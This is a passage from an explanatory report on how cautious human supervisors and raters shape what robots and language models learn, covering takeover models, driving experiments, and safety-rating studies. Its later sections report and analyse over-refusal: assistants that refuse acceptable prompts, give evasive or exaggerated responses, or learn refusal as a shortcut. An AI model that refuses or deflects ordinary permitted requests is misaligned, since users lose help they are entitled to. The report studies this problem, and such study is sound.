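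Rambachan therefore made two assumptions. The first is that certain facts about a defendant, such as a record of missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of risk and not how much the judge minds a mistake. The second is that New York City assigns judges to defendants nearly at random, so the outcomes of people released by lenient judges give some idea of what would have happened to those detained by strict judges. Under these assumptions, no stable preference can explain why a judge would release higher-risk defendants while detaining lower-risk ones. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. The published version (Rambachan, 2024) retained this finding.

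Robot developers could use the same approach by randomly assigning episodes to strict and tolerant supervisors. In a simulator, they could restart from the moment of a takeover and let the robot continue. Estimating the risk of rare failures would still require a lot of data. If the true risk were 1.25% per episode, a hundred unattended episodes would include no failures more than a quarter of the time.

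Even then, a test that looks for wrong rankings would miss a supervisor who thinks every small risk is four times as large as it is, because that supervisor still ranks the situations correctly. Laidlaw and Russell can recover the threshold of a person who ignores some of the evidence, such as an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, though this takes more decisions if the researcher doesn't know what the person ignores. But a person who consistently exaggerates the risk makes the same decisions as an accurate judge with a lower threshold.

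Economists who study discrimination face a similar ambiguity. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) described curves joining all the combinations of preferences and beliefs that produce the same amount of discrimination. The corresponding curve here joins every pair in which *k* times the person's overestimate equals 4. Asking supervisors to estimate *p* and comparing their answers with outcomes would help place them on the curve, if people can put their sense of danger into numbers. Lin and colleagues tried to infer the distortion from choices alone, but their estimates changed a lot when they started the fitting procedure from different values.

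### MILE, a takeover model used for training

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) turned a similar comparison into a training method in *MILE* (model-based intervention learning). Their model first predicts the action the person would take if they had control, treating them as a noisy expert who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is the action's value.

The person must also predict what the robot will do, because they have to decide before seeing its action. The chance of a takeover is

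P(takeover) = Φ(Q of the person's action − average Q of the robot's predicted action − c).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 2 into about 98% and −2 into about 2%. Statisticians call a model of this form a probit model. The term *c* represents the effort of taking over. With c = 3, the setting for Lunar Lander, the person takes over half the time when their own action is better by 3, about 98% of the time when it is better by 5, and about 0.1% of the time when it is no better.

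Under the noisy-expert assumption, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities, so MILE can use the expert's policy in place of *Q*. During training, the robot's policy stands in for the expert's, and a second neural network represents the person's prediction of the robot's actions. Training adjusts both networks so that the formula matches when the person took over, and also adjusts the policy to copy the person's corrections. For robots with continuous controls, Korkmaz and Bıyık gave these two goals equal weight. They discard the prediction network after training.

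Moments without a takeover therefore affect the policy directly. If the person doesn't step in, their own action probably wasn't much better than the one they expected from the robot. Spencer and colleagues treated not stepping in as a sign that the robot's action was good enough. MILE also accounts for the effort of stepping in. With c = 3, a person who could improve on the robot's action by 1 steps in only 2% of the time, so their inaction is poor evidence that the robot's action was the best available.

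Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on Lunar Lander and on three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one round of training on 15 episodes, it beat every other method on all four tasks, except that it tied with HG-DAgger and two other imitation methods on the lander and with RLIF on the peg. In a longer test on the drawer and the peg, with one episode per round, it matched its simulated expert's success rate within 10 rounds. These tests favoured MILE because the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over.

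The tests with people are more informative. A real robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, and its initial policy, learned from 120 demonstrations, could not complete the task. Korkmaz and Bıyık collected three episodes with takeovers per round. After four rounds the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while the copying methods improved little. Ten participants then supervised the same task. They were in control about 30–40% of the time, so always predicting "no takeover" would have been right about 60–70% of the time. MILE predicted takeovers better than this baseline and a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

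The model includes effort but not risk attitude. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, gives the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass. A person is more likely to step in if the glass is full of water than if it is empty. The difference is in the stakes, which belong in *Q*. The formula has no term for a person who minds spilled water four times as much as the task requires.

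If such a person supervised the robot, MILE would have to account for the extra takeovers in some other way. Training could lower the policy's probability of moving near the glass, which would make the robot more cautious. It could also fit the takeovers by modeling the person as expecting the robot to move badly, which would leave the policy largely unchanged. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people predict the robot accurately and leave the effect of wrong predictions to future work. These effects of a nervous supervisor are therefore inferred from the model.

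Even as a measure of effort, *c* is hard to interpret, because Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand for each task. In simulation, they chose values that kept takeovers below 30%. For the real arm, they used c = 70 and widened the normal distribution to a standard deviation of 100, which gives a 24% chance of a takeover even when the person's action is no better than the robot's. The value helps to match how often people step in, but it doesn't measure how hard they find stepping in.

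Takeovers unrelated to danger could help separate the effort of stepping in from attitude to risk. Let *L* be the loss from a robot's slow progress, so that a person steps in when p · k · H + L > c. If the robot is stuck but safe, *p* is about zero and the person's choice depends only on whether *L* exceeds *c*. *Q-OIL* found that people tend to step in when a robot stalls. A developer could use these takeovers to estimate *c* in minutes of lost work, and then use takeovers near hazards to estimate k · H in the same units. The developer would still need a separate estimate of the stakes, *H*.

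MILE also uses only the current situation, whereas people sometimes wait to see whether the robot will recover. Records of people supervising software could add detail about timing. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often each user takes over from a program that operates websites, how much of the work they do, when they step in and whether they hand control back. Even with these measurements, a user who steps in often could have a high *k*, a low *c* or little faith in the program.

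### What the person could have done instead

In all these models, the robot interprets a person's choice by comparing it with the alternatives, so a robot that is wrong about the alternatives can draw the wrong conclusion. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied this problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. They use the term "choice set" for everything a person is able to demonstrate.

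Suppose a person wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright, but the joystick is so awkward that their best attempt spills three-quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes the person could have made any movement, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee, because they passed over many movements that would have spilled less. If the robot assumes this was the only movement the person could make, it learns nothing about their goal, because the demonstration fits every goal equally well.

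Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates the person's options will in the worst case become certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them will in the worst case learn nothing from the demonstrations. They recommend erring towards underestimation. In their study with ten students and three tasks, a robot that compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements inferred the intended goals more accurately than one that assumed the student had unlimited ability.

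Jonnavittula and Losey call the robot that underestimates the options "risk-averse", by which they mean that it stays more uncertain about the person's goal than an ideal learner would. In this report, risk attitude means how heavily a person weighs harm. A robot that is certain its user hates every spill would be timid without being risk-averse in Jonnavittula and Losey's sense. A robot might also meet their definition because it can't tell whether spills matter, and still move recklessly.

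By inference, the same mistake could affect an emergency stop. A supervisor with only a stop button might have preferred to slow the lander down. If the robot's model assumes they could have done so, it will treat the stop as a rejection of any descent, however gentle. Similarly, a rater who had to choose between a careless answer and a refusal, and picked the refusal, might still have accepted a better answer.

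### The rater's threshold

The same rule can describe a rater who chooses between an answer and a refusal. Here *p* is the chance that the answer leads to harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *k* is the rater's extra weight on it. The rater prefers the refusal when p · k · H > c, as before, but *c* is now the value that the user loses if the request was legitimate, because choosing a refusal takes no more effort than choosing an answer.

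For example, a question about mixing cleaning products might have a 2% chance of leading to harm. With H = 20 and c = 1, a rater with k = 1 prefers the answer because 0.4 is less than 1, while a rater with k = 4 prefers the refusal because 1.6 is greater than 1. For the Python question, *p* is close to zero, so both raters should prefer the answer.

A developer who asks raters only which response is safer sets *c* to zero, so any possibility of harm favours a refusal, even for a rater with k = 1. A supervisor's decision differs because the effort of pressing the stop button gives a calm person some reason not to press it. A rater's *p* is also harder to check for accuracy than a supervisor's, because the rater normally sees an answer but not what someone later does with it.

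### Adding the rater to a preference model

The standard reward model predicts a rater's choice from the difference between the scores of two responses, r(A) − r(B). Each score depends on the conversation and the response but not on the rater, so the model can only treat consistent disagreement between two raters as random variation around a shared opinion.

Suppose each rater's score gap in favour of answering is c − p · k · H. In the cleaning-products example, the gap is 0.6 for the calm rater and −0.6 for the cautious one. Under the reward-model formula, the calm rater picks the answer about 65% of the time and the cautious one about 35%. If they supply equal numbers of ratings, the answer is picked 50% of the time overall, and the model scores the answer and the refusal equally. If the cautious rater supplies three-quarters of the ratings, the model scores the refusal about 0.3 points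 higher, so the assistant earns more reward for refusing the same request.

One remedy is to give each rater a separate weight on harm. The score that rater *i* gives to response *A* becomes

r_i(A) = u(A) − k_i · h(A),

where *u* is usefulness and *h* is expected harm, or p · H. Putting these scores into the usual formula gives a prediction for each rater. Training then estimates *u* and *h* for the responses along with a *k* for every rater, so the data must record who made each choice. Raters also need to judge overlapping or randomly assigned comparisons. Otherwise a rater who happens to receive the most dangerous requests may look nervous.

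Laidlaw and Russell similarly divide decisions into groups and estimate a threshold for each. They suggest using this to check whether a doctor applies different standards to patients with and without insurance. Estimating a threshold for each rater would extend their method, and each rater would have to judge enough borderline cases.

Giving each rater a separate weight doesn't remove the identification problem. In the example, weights of 1 and 4 fit the choices if the answer is more useful than the refusal by 1 and more harmful by 0.4. Weights of 2 and 5 fit equally well if the gap in usefulness is 1.4. The developer can therefore infer from the choices that the second rater is more cautious, but not how much caution is right. Separate ratings of usefulness would show whether the gap is 1 or 1.4. The overall scale would still be unknown, because halving both weights and doubling the expected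 harm changes no prediction. Once an independent measure of harm fixes the scale, the developer can train the assistant with k = 1 rather than with its raters' average.

When each rater makes too few choices to estimate a personal weight, a mixture model can look for hidden groups instead. It assumes, for example, that half the raters follow one set of scores and half follow another:

P(A preferred to B) = ½ · P₁(A preferred to B) + ½ · P₂(A preferred to B).

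Training estimates both sets of scores and, in practice, the size of each group. Nobody has to label raters as calm or cautious beforehand, but the developer needs more than one choice from each person. If everyone votes once on the cleaning-products question, a 50% result could come from two opposed groups or from raters who are all undecided. If each person judges two very similar questions, an undecided rater's two verdicts match 50% of the time, while verdicts from raters in the example's two groups match about 54% of the time. Detecting such a small gap takes many raters. If one group favored an answer 95% of the time and the other favored it 5% of the time, each rater's verdicts would match about 90% of the time, and the division would be easy to see.

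## Experiments on robots trained from takeovers

In most of the simulations described so far, the supervisor judged one action at a time and stepped in when that action was worth much less than the best alternative. *Q-OIL* compared this assumption with how people supervise a robot. Eight participants familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm on three object-handling tasks. The arm learned while they supervised it, and they could take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

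To score these steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of states and actions. The robot earned a reward only for finishing the task, so the value of a state depends on how far away the finish is:

V ≈ γ^n,

where *n* is the number of steps the best policy would still need. With γ = 0.99, a robot 60 steps from finishing is in a state worth about 0.55, and a robot 30 steps away is in a state worth about 0.74.

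### People took over when progress stopped

The value of the robot's action, as a share of the value of the best action, was nearly the same when participants took over as when they didn't, so they did not seem to react to single bad actions. But the robot had made less progress than usual in the steps leading up to a takeover. This held for every participant and every task.

The formula for V suggests why a supervisor can learn so little from single actions. A robot that waits for one step when it could have moved closer loses 1% of the possible value, and nine wasted steps lose about 9%. A supervisor who tolerates a 5% loss on each action would never object, even if the robot waited forever. A person who watches for a while would presumably see the losses add up and could object.

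If so, people who take over when a robot stalls are already penalising timidity, and even their emergency stops would carry information about the task. The study did not test emergency stops alone, because its participants could also correct the arm.

The participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress, but the study does not make clear whether the researchers told them to use that standard. If the researchers did, the finding partly reflects those instructions rather than the participants' own habits.

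The simulated arm also couldn't break anything or hurt anyone, so failures did little harm and slow progress had more influence on the decision to step in. The same person supervising a real arm next to a colleague might stop fast but acceptable movements long before the arm could stall. A study of eight people in simulation can't show how they would weigh physical danger against slow progress.

### The corrections were often poor

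The arm needed on average 3.2 times as many steps to finish after a person's corrective action as after the best action, as estimated using the reference policy. The ratio was 1.9 for actions taken from recorded demonstrations. The arm progressed more slowly toward finishing than the reference policy would have during 83% of takeovers, and 30% of takeovers left it farther from finishing than before. Individual corrective actions were still worth more than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

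Clumsy and cautious people would both score low on this measure, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A robot that copied their corrections might learn to work slowly in either case. It would be learning timidity from how the person took over, even though the person had stepped in because the robot was too slow.

The final policies also acted differently from their human supervisors. Reference values learned by reinforcement learning rated the policies' actions at least as highly as the human actions in the same states. Yet the people and the policies both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, so *Q-OIL* attributes the gap to different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The reference values may also slightly underrate the human actions, because reinforcement learning may undervalue a route that the reference policy rarely took in training.

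### A takeover model based on progress

Researchers still need simulated supervisors because experiments with people are slow. *Q-OIL* therefore proposes a model in which the chance of a takeover depends on recent progress:

P(takeover) = α if V(now) − V(*k* steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise.

Here α and β are fixed probabilities, estimated from how often the participants intervened. The researchers chose *k* and δ by trying many combinations on the human data and used the same values for every person and task.

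The model predicts individual takeovers poorly, though better than the alternatives. On data held out from the main analysis, it predicted 61% of the moments when a person intervened, but only 17.5% of its predicted interventions were correct. A model based on the value of single actions predicted 45% of those moments, and 11% of its predicted interventions were correct. Random guessing at the rate people intervened scored about 8% on both measures.

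Its fitted settings also complicate the claim that people respond to stalling. The best window was nine steps and the best δ was −0.158, so the value has to fall by at least 0.158 over nine steps to count as a lack of progress. A robot that stays still has a change of zero, so it doesn't meet this threshold. Under the formula for V, a robot 60 steps from the finish would have to end up about 94 steps away to meet it. Moving directly away for nine steps wouldn't be enough, though dropping the object might be.

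This calculation is only a rough guide, because learned values are noisier than those the formula gives. But the fitted model seems better at detecting setbacks than hovering. The evidence that people penalise timidity comes more from the recorded behaviour, which included takeovers after the value had only levelled off.

The progress-based model was much better at predicting how learning methods would rank under human supervision. Four people supervised six methods on two of the tasks, in 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The progress-based model gave the same ranking of all six methods as the human runs, a match that a random ordering would have a 1 in 720 chance of producing. The rankings from the action-based and random models matched less closely.

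This is encouraging for developers choosing between methods, but the ranking is based on four people and two tasks. Some of the order was also easy to get right, because two of the methods failed to learn within the steps allowed. One of them, RLIF, penalises the steps before a takeover. Its failure doesn't show that it made the arms timid, since an arm that waited and an arm that fumbled would both count as unsuccessful.

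An arm that never finishes its task does lower the success rate. In later tests on a real arm with a single supervisor, the researchers also counted successes per 1,000 steps, which would be lower for an arm that finished but took too long. They used these measures to compare training methods and did not vary how cautious the supervisor was.

### Late takeovers

People who wait to see whether a robot will recover sometimes take over too late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot drifting off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the correction shows the robot how to avoid a tree but may not show it how to stay on the path.

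Researchers measured how much late takeovers reduce a robot's performance, using a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated supervisor. HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's corrections, earned an average reward of 4,165 when the takeovers were prompt, 3,714 when they were moderately late and 3,343 when they were very late. The amount of expert data was the same each time, so the difference came from the timing.

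To learn more from late takeovers, Zhu and colleagues assume that a supervisor keeps a running total of the robot's recent errors and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance. They call this tolerance an intervention threshold, but it is a limit on accumulated error, not on the chance of failure. It is higher for a distracted or trusting supervisor than for an attentive one.

Suppose a supervisor takes over during one stretch of driving when their tolerance is 3, and lets another stretch pass when their tolerance is 1. The errors in the first stretch must total more than 3 and those in the second no more than 1, so the first was worse. If the tolerances are swapped, the first total is above 1 and the second is at most 3, so either could be larger. The method therefore compares a takeover only with stretches that passed under the same or a lower tolerance.

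Training fits a cost to these comparisons with the formula used for a language model's reward model, so that the worse stretch gets the higher cost. The method shares some of the reward model's weaknesses, since the takeovers show which stretch was worse but not how much caution the task needs. The comparisons worked badly by themselves, so Zhu and colleagues add a second term that ties the cost to the distance from an expert's action. The final policy balances keeping the cost low against copying the expert's corrections, and Zhu and colleagues warn that setting costs too high makes the policy conservative.

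In the driving tests, human experts supervised a simulated car and rated each takeover from 1 to 4. A 1 meant a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown. A 2 meant the car had slowed down a lot or missed a clear chance to finish, and a 4 meant it had crashed or the expert could no longer save it. The experts therefore had some reason to take over when the car drove timidly, although the highest ratings were only for danger.

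On a simulated highway, the car trained this way drove slightly more cautiously than one trained with HG-DAgger, with an average speed of 2.23 compared with 2.34, but it travelled 928 units on average instead of 510. It crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger.

The method from Spencer and colleagues produced the fastest car, at a speed of 2.77, but the car crashed or left the road on every run and covered only 130 units. Late takeovers made it reckless rather than timid, because the method treats most driving before a takeover as good enough. When experts react late, the approved examples include risky driving, so the learned cost function is too optimistic.

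A simulated left turn across traffic gave different results. The car could complete the turn, crash or leave its lane, or run out of time. Zhu and colleagues report how often the first two outcomes occurred, and subtracting those from the total gives the third.

| Method | Completed the turn | Crashed or left its lane | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 52.0% | 44.9% | 3.1% |
| Spencer and colleagues | 48.1% | 43.8% | 8.1% |
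| Zhu and colleagues | 51.3% | 39.9% | 8.8% |

Compared with HG-DAgger, the delay-aware method had 5 percentage points fewer crashes and other violations but completed no more turns. The extra safe runs ended with the car still waiting, which the crash rate alone would not show. These differences are about the size of the variation between results, so they only weakly suggest timidity. Waiting may also have been correct, because other cars in the simulator sometimes crashed and blocked the junction.

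### Driving experiments that measure progress

The small-car experiments by Spencer and colleagues can't show whether takeovers made the car timid. On the real car, Spencer and colleagues measured collisions, jerkiness and distance from obstacles, but did not report speed or time to finish. The distances show no sign of excessive caution, since the trained car kept an average of 0.40 metres from obstacles while the human driver kept 0.68 metres.

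Their simulations had the same gap. One set scored actions on boundary violations, sharpness of turning, distance from obstacles and distance from the intended path, but not directly on speed. In another, a racing game, the car accelerated at a constant low rate and had no brakes, so it couldn't have learned to slow down. The racing experiment showed that inconsistent supervision limits learning. The simulated expert gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, and the takeover-based methods stopped improving early.

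Spencer and colleagues also proved that their method, learning from emergency stops alone, makes close to the fewest mistakes possible for the kind of policy they use. A mistake is any action that the expert does not consider good enough, so a parked car would satisfy the guarantee if the expert never objected to parked cars.

Two more recent projects measured speed directly. Both used the Bench2Drive test, which has 220 simulated routes with difficult traffic. In both, the supervisor was a program that has perfect information about the road and other vehicles and takes over according to fixed rules. Fear and fatigue don't affect its thresholds, so the projects show what robots can learn from takeovers without those influences.

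In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had the program take over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when the car's steering differed too much from its own. They first trained the car to copy the program's actions and then to prefer them to its own. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a stronger driving model that describes its next move in words before acting. Their program took over when the car was about to crash, failed to slow behind another vehicle, or got stuck because it had missed chances to change lanes.

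| Measure | Liu and colleagues, before | After | Gao and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 61.8 | 71.4 | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| Routes finished on time without violations | 25.4% | 40.8% | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Speed score relative to traffic | 194.9 | 193.3 | 248.8 | 249.0 |

Neither car slowed down noticeably as it became safer. So training on takeovers doesn't have to make a car timid, at least when it can already drive and the supervisor also shows it what to do. The lander trained by RLIF had neither advantage.

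But a car can drive at a normal speed for most of a route and still fail to move off after stopping. Liu and colleagues call this problem inertia and describe it as common in policies that copy demonstrations. They added a rule that pressed the accelerator for one second if the car had been still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before any training on takeovers, the rule cut the share of routes on which the car ran out of time from 28.8% to 14.3%. It also led to more traffic violations, and the success rate barely changed.

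Takeovers did not cause this inertia, but after training the car still tended to stay put at traffic lights and still needed the rule. Liu and colleagues attribute the inertia to the underlying model, which could detect a traffic light but not recognise its colour. The supervisor's instructions may also have contributed, because they based takeovers on collisions or steering, and a car waiting safely at a junction gives little reason for one.

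Gao and colleagues did include takeovers for a car that was stuck. When they tested their models without a similar rule for moving off, time-outs fell from 12.4% before training to 9.2% after. This fits the idea that a robot stops stalling only if a supervisor objects to it. But they did not repeat the training without those takeovers, and other changes could have caused the drop. They had also added written warnings about danger for the second before each takeover and a further stage of reinforcement learning.

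Gao and colleagues measured safety by time to collision, which has to be reported alongside speed because a car can raise it just by slowing down. Time to collision is the distance to a road user ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing in. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 4 metres per second has 5 seconds. If it slows so that it closes at 2 metres per second, it has 10 seconds, whether or not the extra margin is useful. In their tests, average time to collision rose by 12% while the speed score stayed the same, so the car probably gained most of that margin by anticipating hazards better rather than by driving more slowly.

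### Caution that starts in the learner

A robot might also become cautious because of how it chooses its teachers. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, trained a simulated student to reach a goal on a grid with advice from five teachers. Each teacher was a program that had learned the same task under a different reward scheme. The student followed whichever teacher had the highest total reward so far. It chose the one labelled conservative 93% of the time, although that teacher's scheme gave a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and another's gave 100.

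Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for consistency over high rewards. They also acknowledge that their selection rule creates some aversion to risk, because an unskilled student collects many penalties for wasted steps before it reaches the goal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the conservative scheme deducted 0.05 per step, while another deducted only 0.01 and gave twice the reward for reaching the goal. If avoiding early penalties were the only factor, the student should have chosen the second scheme's teacher. A rule based on running totals may also keep the student with whichever teacher gets ahead first, though this is a guess.

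The experiment is weak evidence about timid robots because it included no people and no takeovers. All five schemes reward reaching the goal and penalise each step, so the shortest route is best under any of them, and choosing the conservative teacher need not make the student behave more cautiously. The experiment would also have to be repeated with other selection rules before the preference for that teacher could count as a general property of learners. It does show that the rule for deciding which advice to trust can favour one teacher even when no teacher has asked for caution.

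### From a supervisor's attitude to a trained policy

To show that a nervous supervisor makes a robot timid, an experiment would have to measure or change the supervisor's attitude, train a robot on the resulting takeovers, and then measure the robot's progress as well as its safety. None of the experiments described here does all of this with human supervisors.

Spencer and colleagues varied a simulated expert's readiness to intervene, but they scored the trained policy by comparing its actions with the expert's and did not include speed in the score. Zhu and colleagues changed how late a simulated supervisor reacted and then trained a humanoid, but reported only its reward and how often its runs ended early. How late a supervisor reacts is also different from how nervous they are, because a person who waits may trust the robot, accept the risk or be looking at something else.

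The driving tests by Zhu and colleagues come closer, because people supervised the car and the results included speed and distance. The experts also reported how late they had been to take over. But Zhu and colleagues assumed that people would trust the car more as it improved, and raised the target tolerance during the experiment to imitate this. They did not ask the experts how much they trusted the car or how likely they thought a crash was. They also did not train one car on takeovers from nervous people and another on takeovers from relaxed people.

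*Q-OIL* recorded when people intervened and trained robots on their takeovers, but it did not measure trust or perceived risk. Lin and colleagues varied the risk people faced, but without takeovers. Combining the two approaches would be fairly simple in a simulator. Researchers could tell one group of supervisors that a crash would cost them part of their payment and another that it would not, ask both groups to estimate the danger, and train a separate robot from each group's takeovers. If the robots were equally safe but the first group's robot was slower or finished fewer tasks, the supervisors' attitude would be the likely cause.

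## Experiments on language models trained from safety ratings

Developers of language models have sometimes changed what raters reward, and sometimes kept the ratings but changed the rest of the training. Comparing the results gives some idea of how much over-refusal comes from cautious raters and how much from the way a model learns. The earliest evidence came incidentally from Anthropic's work on an assistant.

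Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers chose the more helpful response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response. The conversation continued from that response, so it tended to become more harmful. The core dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

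Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues blamed an imbalance in what the models had to learn. A model can score high on harmlessness by recognising a sensitive request and saying that it can't answer, but there is no similar shortcut to helpfulness. During training, the harmlessness score rose to the top of the range in the human data, while the helpfulness score stayed in the ordinary range.

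The harmlessness data also showed the models only what not to do. After the first turn, they never saw a very good response to a harmful request, such as one that explained the harm and tried to dissuade the user. This seems similar to an emergency stop, which gives a robot no better action to copy.

Increasing the share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning reduced over-refusal but did not eliminate it. The harmlessness ratings did not change, so this result supports a learning explanation for over-refusal.

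The prior policy probably had little influence on the result. Bai and colleagues deducted 0.001 points of reward for each unit of KL divergence from it, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. Under the reward-model formula, a response that scores 0.1 points higher than another has only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. The lander experiments suggest that a stronger penalty for diverging from a helpful prior policy might have reduced the exaggeration, but this is an inference from robots.

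The ratings were also noisy. Crowdworkers largely used their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons (random guessing would give 50%). The agreement rate doesn't show whether the workers were more or less cautious than the researchers.

### Changing the instructions and the feedback

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, put more of the blame on the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasiveness. The earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation.

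*Constitutional AI* says that workers had simply picked the more harmless response, which probably favoured evasive ones. This doesn't quite match the earlier description, in which workers picked the more harmful response. A footnote in *Constitutional AI* gives that procedure as another possible cause of the evasiveness. Under both procedures, workers had no instruction to mark down needless refusals.

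For their new tests, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful, open response to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the assistant trained on the old human data scored worse on harmlessness late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Its lead over a model trained only for helpfulness was also much smaller than in the earlier work.

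So the instructions seem to have changed how people judged the same kind of behaviour, though the workers also came from a different company, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers used the new instructions only to compare finished models, so they did not show that an assistant trained on the new judgments would be less evasive.

The researchers also changed the training by replacing human judgments of harm with those of an AI model. A helpful model first answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised and rewrote its answers according to principles drawn at random from a list of 16, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewrites. Next, a language model compared pairs of responses and picked the better one under one of the principles. The researchers used its 182,831 choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness to train the reward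 model for reinforcement learning.

The resulting assistant was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. But the prompts were mostly attempts to provoke harm, and a curt refusal to help someone hack a neighbour's wifi is not over-refusal. The result is stronger evidence that the assistant refused in a better way than that it refused fewer harmless requests. The training and the source of the feedback also changed together, so the result can't show how much the human raters had contributed.

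Too much training on AI feedback also produced exaggerated responses. The assistant became harsh towards users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most provocative prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Overconfident labels also made the responses more extreme. When the AI judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave nearly 100% probability to one response. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% improved the assistant's behaviour. In the reward-model formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 points between the two responses' scores, while a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6. The limit left the judge's choices unchanged but reduced the effect of each one on the assistant's training.

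### A safety reward made from rules

General instructions such as "choose the less harmful response" leave much to the judge's discretion. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI's annotators ranked responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

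Mu and colleagues put much more detailed instructions directly into the reward. They began with a policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy specifies which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse briefly, and which it should refuse more sympathetically.

They then broke each kind of response down into propositions, simple statements about the response that are either true or false, such as "contains an apology", "says the model can't comply", "judges the user" or "contains disallowed content". Rules specify which combinations are best for each kind of request. The ideal response to the Python question gives the command and does not refuse. If the user asks for help building a bomb, the ideal response apologises briefly, declines and says nothing more.

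A separate language model, the grader, reads the response and gives a probability that each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues found that language models judge narrow propositions like these more accurately than they rate a whole response against a long policy. The probabilities are also used to calculate five broader grades, ranging from ideal to disallowed. Together, the probabilities and grades make up 18 to 23 numbers, depending on the kind of request, written φ₁, φ₂ and so on.

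The reward for response *c* to prompt *p* is

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(p, c).

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in its data. The weights wᵢ determine how much each proposition or grade adds to or subtracts from the reward.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. The rules say which of any two responses is better, and training minimises the average of

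max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

This loss is zero when the better response leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions 2 points and a polite refusal 1 point, the loss is 2, and the rules must raise the refusal 2 points relative to the instructions to bring the loss to zero. If the helpfulness model gives the Python command 3 points and a refusal 0, the loss is already zero and no correction is needed. These scores are illustrative.

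The researchers still had to hand-label 518 responses, which they used to improve the wording of the grader's questions. But no annotator had to compare responses for safety, and the rules penalise a needless refusal as soon as the policy produces one in training.

### Fewer refusals, with some loss of safety

Mu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary human ratings. The annotators knew the policies, had labelled similar prompts for several months and had detailed guidelines. They collected four responses to each prompt and scored each from 1 to 7. When the model should refuse a request, for example, a perfect refusal scored 7, a long-winded one scored lower, and disallowed content scored 1.

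In the main human evaluation, researchers from the team judged responses to 283 acceptable prompts and 70 that called for a firm refusal, without knowing which model had written each response. A further test used 790 prompts that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged as unsafe in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same moderation model and a second safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, checked the responses.

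| Measure | Helpfulness data only | Human safety data added | Rules added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable prompts not refused (human evaluation) | 98.13% | 84.70% | 97.01% |
| No unsafe content (human evaluation) | 93.64% | 100% | 97.27% |
| No unsafe content on WildChat (moderation model) | 73.70% | 98.99% | 95.90% |
| No unsafe content on WildChat (Llama Guard 2) | 85.67% | 98.76% | 95.19% |

The model trained with rules avoided most of the over-refusal that came with human safety data, but it also produced more unsafe content. On WildChat, both classifiers flagged about four times as many of its responses as of those from the model trained on human data. A developer who cares most about preventing harm might still prefer the human data.

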